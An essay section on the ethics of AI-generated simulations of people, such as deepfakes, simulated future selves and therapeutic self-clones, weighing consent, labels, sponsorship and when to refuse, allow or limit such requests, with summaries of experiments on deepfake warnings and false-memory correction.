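An AI system has to answer requests before philosophers agree on a definition. Anne Barnhill argues that in applied ethics it often matters less to define manipulation than to find the feature that makes an influence look manipulative, and then ask whether that feature is a problem. The smoker's two portraits suggest six questions of this kind:

- Who asked for the simulation? People who ask for help with a goal they have chosen are in a different position from people who receive a simulation unprompted.
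- Who will see it? Fake footage can damage its subject's reputation if other people see it, and the subject's beliefs about themselves if they see it.
- Will anyone present it as fact? This includes false records of the past and confident forecasts of the future.
- Whose interest does it serve? An insurer and a smoker may both gain if he quits, but only the insurer gains if he panics and buys cover he doesn't need.
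- Is it one-sided?
- Can the person stop? They should be able to end the conversation, delete the simulation, and check what it tells them with somebody else.

An AI system should refuse to present an invented record to its subject as fact, because the subject can't agree to the deception without ending it. A one-sided simulation, however, can be harmless. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and asks for a simulation of her older self that will urge her not to go back when she wavers. It would be emotional and one-sided, but she chose the option it argues for. The same technique would be abusive if her partner requested the simulation to urge her to return.

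The table applies the questions to eight requests.

| Request | Answer | Reasons and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fake footage to make someone doubt their memory | Refuse | The victim hasn't agreed to it and will take it as fact. It works only if she doesn't know it is fake. |
| A false video of a suspect for an interrogation | Refuse | The suspect will see it as evidence, can't easily leave or check it, and may be innocent. |
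| A future self that sells a product | Refuse | The seller is inventing a satisfied customer and giving them the buyer's face. |
| A future self for a career choice | Allow with limits | The user asks for it and can stop, but may mistake an invented life for a forecast. Show good and disappointing outcomes for each option, and accept no money from colleges or employers. |
| A self-clone for a therapist's client | Allow with limits | It is meant to help the client, but could repeat her worst opinions of herself. She should agree to its purpose and be able to delete it, and the therapist should review the conversations. |
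| A sports video with the learner's face on a skilled athlete | Allow | The learner asks for it, knows about the edit and can judge the technique. The standard should be within reach. |
| An aged face in a savings app | Allow with limits | Saving helps many users, but the app's owner may profit too. Make the picture optional, don't exaggerate the ageing, and don't use it to sell a particular investment. |
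| A simulated self that argues for a candidate | Refuse | It suggests to the voter that she already agrees. |

A detective could object to some of these refusals by pointing out that deceiving suspects is often legal, or by describing a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses that example to show that manipulation can sometimes be justified. But anyone can type such a story, and an AI system has no way to confirm it. A fabricated video may also lead to a false confession, which wouldn't help find the bomb.

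A shopper who asks to see herself in a coat can judge by looking whether it suits her. But a simulation of her older self saying that a pension plan made her happy makes a false claim, because it describes a life she hasn't lived. The seller can explain what the plan offers without the simulation.

A system that refuses to use a simulation of a voter to persuade her can still discuss politics, and can give her the best case for a candidate as an ordinary answer if she asks. Having her own likeness make the case adds no new reasons, and may lead her to defend views she never held, as Swedish voters did when researchers secretly altered their survey answers. But the system could reasonably help a voter who wants to hear two versions of herself debate the election.

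### Does a label remove the influence?

A label is the easiest safeguard to add, and researchers have tested it more than any other. Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. In their second experiment, 32 of the 37 people who got no warning (86%) judged him guilty because of the video, compared with 16 of the 34 (47%) who were warned that this particular video was fake. In a control group, slot machine noise drowned out the confession, and 5 of 48 people (10%) based a guilty verdict on the video.

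The label therefore removed about half of the effect. Some viewers may not have believed the label, but across the three experiments, about half of those who said the video was fake after a warning still relied on it to judge guilt. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the set-up may partly explain this. The official was a character in a story, and participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot, much as filmgoers accept that a character is guilty although they know he is played by an actor.

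*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments with 1,250 people in each. In a deepfaked podcast, a woman accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. Viewers who were warned that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was probably false were less inclined to think him guilty than unwarned viewers, but more inclined than people who had never seen it. Even combining the warning with the information that the woman had fraud convictions only halved the video's effect.

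Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep believing a discredited accusation when they have no other explanation of what happened. In their story, somebody had hit the victim and nobody else was under suspicion. If they are right, a useful correction would include what really happened as well as what is fake. In the Warwick gambling study, students would learn that they had answered correctly and that the researchers had changed the tick on the monitor to a cross.

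A vague label can do harm. When Clark and Lewandowsky reminded people that deepfakes exist, viewers became less confident of an official's guilt even when his confession was real, though they were no more likely to think the video was fake. Falsely telling viewers that the real confession was a deepfake made them more inclined to believe it was one. An abusive partner could discredit real footage of his abuse by calling it a deepfake.

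### Correcting fake footage of yourself

The people in these experiments judged strangers. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012) tested what happens when people learn that footage of themselves is fake. As in the earlier copied-actions experiment, the researchers showed 20 people doctored clips suggesting they had performed actions they hadn't. About four hours later, the researchers told them which clips were fake. The table shows how strongly people believed and remembered performing each kind of action, on an eight-point scale.

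| Action | Belief before correction | Belief after | Memory before correction | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really performed | 7.2 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Suggested by a fake clip | 5.9 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Neither performed nor suggested | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The correction lowered belief in the faked actions to about the level of actions that had never come up. Memories of the faked actions faded less, and still felt stronger than memories of actions that no clip had suggested. People could apparently picture themselves saluting or clapping while accepting that they hadn't done it.

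This result is more encouraging for labels than the one from the deepfaked confessions, and it fits the idea that people can use a correction more effectively when they have their own memories to check it against. But the actions were trivial, the correction came within hours, and people had little reason to doubt the researchers who gave it. Confidence in the real actions also fell slightly. That may only reflect the passing of time, which the study couldn't rule out because it had no comparison group that went without the correction.

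Corrections may also work for richer false memories. *Unringing the bell* reports successful debriefing after a study that planted detailed false memories. It also describes a method that Oeberst and colleagues developed for people who had been led over three interviews to recall plausible childhood events that never happened. The researchers reminded them that a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's story, and explained that people reconstruct the past when they remember it. A therapist could try something similar with a victim of fabricated footage, but only after someone had discovered that the footage was fake.

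An AI label has less effect when a simulation is used to make an argument than when it is passed off as evidence. In the experiment on policy messages that PsyPost reported, people believed the AI label but were persuaded anyway. A simulated future self may likewise be as persuasive with an "AI-generated" label as without one.

### Consent, balance and sponsors

Nobody seems to have tested whether people respond differently to a simulation of themselves after agreeing to its persuasive purpose. The nearest evidence is the basic-income experiment, in which one openly persuasive conversation changed people's views far more than eight weeks of covert argument. This shows that people can be persuaded even when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. It doesn't show that consent makes them easier to persuade, because the open conversation contained much more argument. The case for asking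 people's consent is that they can then refuse, prepare their objections, or choose a different goal.

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation can invalidate consent, so how a company asks for consent also matters. It shouldn't use a simulated future self to ask whether the user would like more advice from future selves. It could ask on a plain screen before the face appears, and state the simulation's purpose as well as the data it uses. The purpose could be worded like this: "This simulation will try to persuade you to save more."

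Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four principles for AI future selves. Systems should show several futures by default, make clear that each is only one possibility, let users correct or rewrite a character that feels wrong, and act as conversation partners instead of advisers. The proposals are sensible, but the life-paths experiment tested only the number of futures. No group went without the other protections, so the experiment can't show whether they make a difference.

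Repeated statements of uncertainty may help users who would otherwise take the story as a forecast, but it is hard to keep "this is one possible future" in mind while a character with your face describes your children. A system could make the uncertainty clearer by building it into the story, for example by generating three different lives for the same career, one of them disappointing. That would also correct a bias in the life-paths system, which balanced the two options against each other but made every life a success. The disappointments should be ordinary, such as dull work or a long commute, because imagining disasters can distress people.

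Poonsiriwong and colleagues also warn that a career app with commercial partners could create vivid futures mainly for the partners' jobs or courses, and users might feel that they had chosen freely. The researchers expect this persuasion to be particularly hard to detect because it would come through the users' own face, voice and values.

One remedy is disclosure. Rosenberg wants virtual salespeople to look distinct from real people, say when they are promoting something and name the sponsor. This would give customers a reason to discount the pitch, but they still couldn't check an invented life, and the results on authorship labels suggest that people may believe a disclosure without adjusting for it. For choices as consequential as a career, banning sponsors is safer because it removes the motive to favour one future. A ban wouldn't remove every bias, since a language model may still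 suggest bolder lives to richer users.

### Designing a self-clone for therapy

*Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed guidance on self-clones. The researchers interviewed 16 mental health professionals and six prospective users for about an hour each. The resulting framework covers everyday difficulties, not clinical conditions. Designers who use it must decide which therapy the clone will support, how it should behave and how to prevent harm.

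The professionals saw several uses for clones in therapy. Some therapies encourage people to talk with parts of themselves, such as an inner critic or a frightened child, and a clone could speak as these parts. In the "empty chair" exercise, a client speaks to an imagined person or to another side of themselves, and a clone could answer. Hearing their own unkind thoughts from a clone might also make those thoughts easier to question.

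They didn't want a perfect copy, which one said would reproduce all of the client's insecurities, fears and judgements. Several worried that if someone who thinks badly of herself heard the same opinions from her clone, she would believe them more strongly. Prospective users shared this fear, and one described an "echo chamber of negative thoughts". But a relentlessly cheerful clone could also fail, because it might feel false to someone who is depressed or flatter someone who needs criticism.

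The professionals disagreed even about whether a clone should say "we". Some liked it because it sounds companionable. Others preferred a clone that is clearly separate, because they thought "we" could confuse people about the boundary between themselves and the clone. It is also unclear how quickly a clone should change. It may keep repeating views the client has outgrown if it updates slowly, or mistake her mood on one bad evening for a lasting trait if it updates quickly.

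One piece of advice in Shirvani and colleagues' framework conflicts with the rest. They suggest that when a clone doesn't match its user, designers can present the mismatch as the view of a future self who has grown and healed, which makes a software error look like wisdom. Elsewhere they say that users should understand a clone's replies as approximations, not as memories or insight into who they really are, and propose reminders when someone asks about their deeper motives or a high-stakes decision. The second approach is more honest, and a system should follow it when the two conflict.

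The interviews are good for identifying risks but can't show how common they are or which safeguards work. Nobody used a clone in the study. All but one of the professionals had little or no experience with AI tools, and the six prospective users averaged about 22 years old. The framework also doesn't cover clones with the user's face or voice.

The case for session limits rests on judgement. Shirvani and colleagues suggest them for groups such as young people and those confused about their identity, and worry that an always-available clone could replace human company. They doubt that reminders to take a break would fully offset its appeal. Their earlier experiment gives limited support to the worry. People who found their clone believable reported more engagement than people who talked with a counsellor chatbot, but clone users as a whole did not. A fixed limit, however, could cut off a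 distressed person mid-conversation. It seems better to use Shirvani and colleagues' "soft landing", in which the clone helps the user sum up, steers them back to other people and then stops.

The case for clinical oversight is stronger, because a therapist can notice when a client is getting worse and can offer an outside view that a copy of the client can't. The professionals described anything from occasional checks of the transcripts to guidance during the conversation. But therapists could be expected to recommend their own involvement, and no trial has compared supervised with unsupervised clones. Oversight also costs money and reduces privacy. People may tell a clone things they wouldn't tell a therapist, which is part of its appeal, and they may stop if the therapist is reading.

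Shirvani and colleagues also want users to have a simple way to delete their clone. We don't need a psychological experiment to justify this, since a company can't misuse a clone that no longer exists. But deleting the clone doesn't remove copies that somebody has already saved or undo what the user has come to believe. Deleting the video would not have helped the participants who could still picture actions they knew they hadn't performed.

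### When the system can't know

An AI system often lacks the answers to the six questions. Someone who asks for a video of a man taking cash from a till may be making a film, training shop staff or preparing a false accusation, and the system cannot see who will watch it. It can still check whether the request involves a real person, a realistic recording and an act that would harm that person if anyone believed it. When all three are present, the system should offer to use an invented face instead. This would serve the film-maker and the trainer almost as well, but would make the video useless for accusing a real person.

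This rule would miss some of the most effective fakes. The Warwick gambling clip needed only a small change to a genuine recording, and a request for such a change looks like routine editing. A system can't refuse every small change to a video, so invisible marks that record an edit are useful here, though they help only people who think to check for them.

Companies that build complete products can reasonably be held to stricter rules on consent and sponsorship than general-purpose image models, because they have more information and control. The company behind a savings app, for example, can check who has logged in, match the face to a live recording, and decide what appears beside the picture. A general-purpose model that receives a photo and a request to age it can usually comply, because an unwanted aged portrait does much less damage than a false record of a crime.

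Refusing too readily also has drawbacks. A client might ask for a clone that voices her harshest thoughts so that she can practise answering them. Out of context, this looks like a request for abuse, but a filter that blocked it would block a recognised kind of therapy. One professional told Shirvani and colleagues that many people need counselling to "disturb" them before they can change. Another warned that an AI can't judge when it is pushing too hard. A system could ask what the exercise is for and whether a therapist is involved, begin gently, and stop if the user becomes distressed.

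The harm done by a refusal also depends on how well the tool works. Nobody has shown that a self-clone helps people more than an ordinary counsellor chatbot, so a system that is unsure about a fragile user can offer an ordinary chatbot conversation instead without depriving them of a proven treatment. Self-modelling exercise videos have better evidence and smaller risks, so refusing them is harder to justify.

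Even a well-designed system will change some decisions, as the life-paths experiment did by showing people a future self for each option. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe balanced presentation as free of directional bias. That may be true of the group as a whole, but someone who arrived leaning towards medicine and left leaning towards law has still been influenced. She may have heard a good argument for an option she had neglected or been won over by an appealing story.

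The system can't easily tell which, but it can give her a chance to find out. Before the conversation, it could ask her to write down her reasons for each option. Afterwards, it could set out the new considerations in plain text, without the simulation's face or voice, and ask for her preference again a few days later. Nobody has tested whether this would undo a hasty change of mind, but it would take little effort. It matters most before a step that is hard to reverse, such as resigning from a job or turning down a university place.
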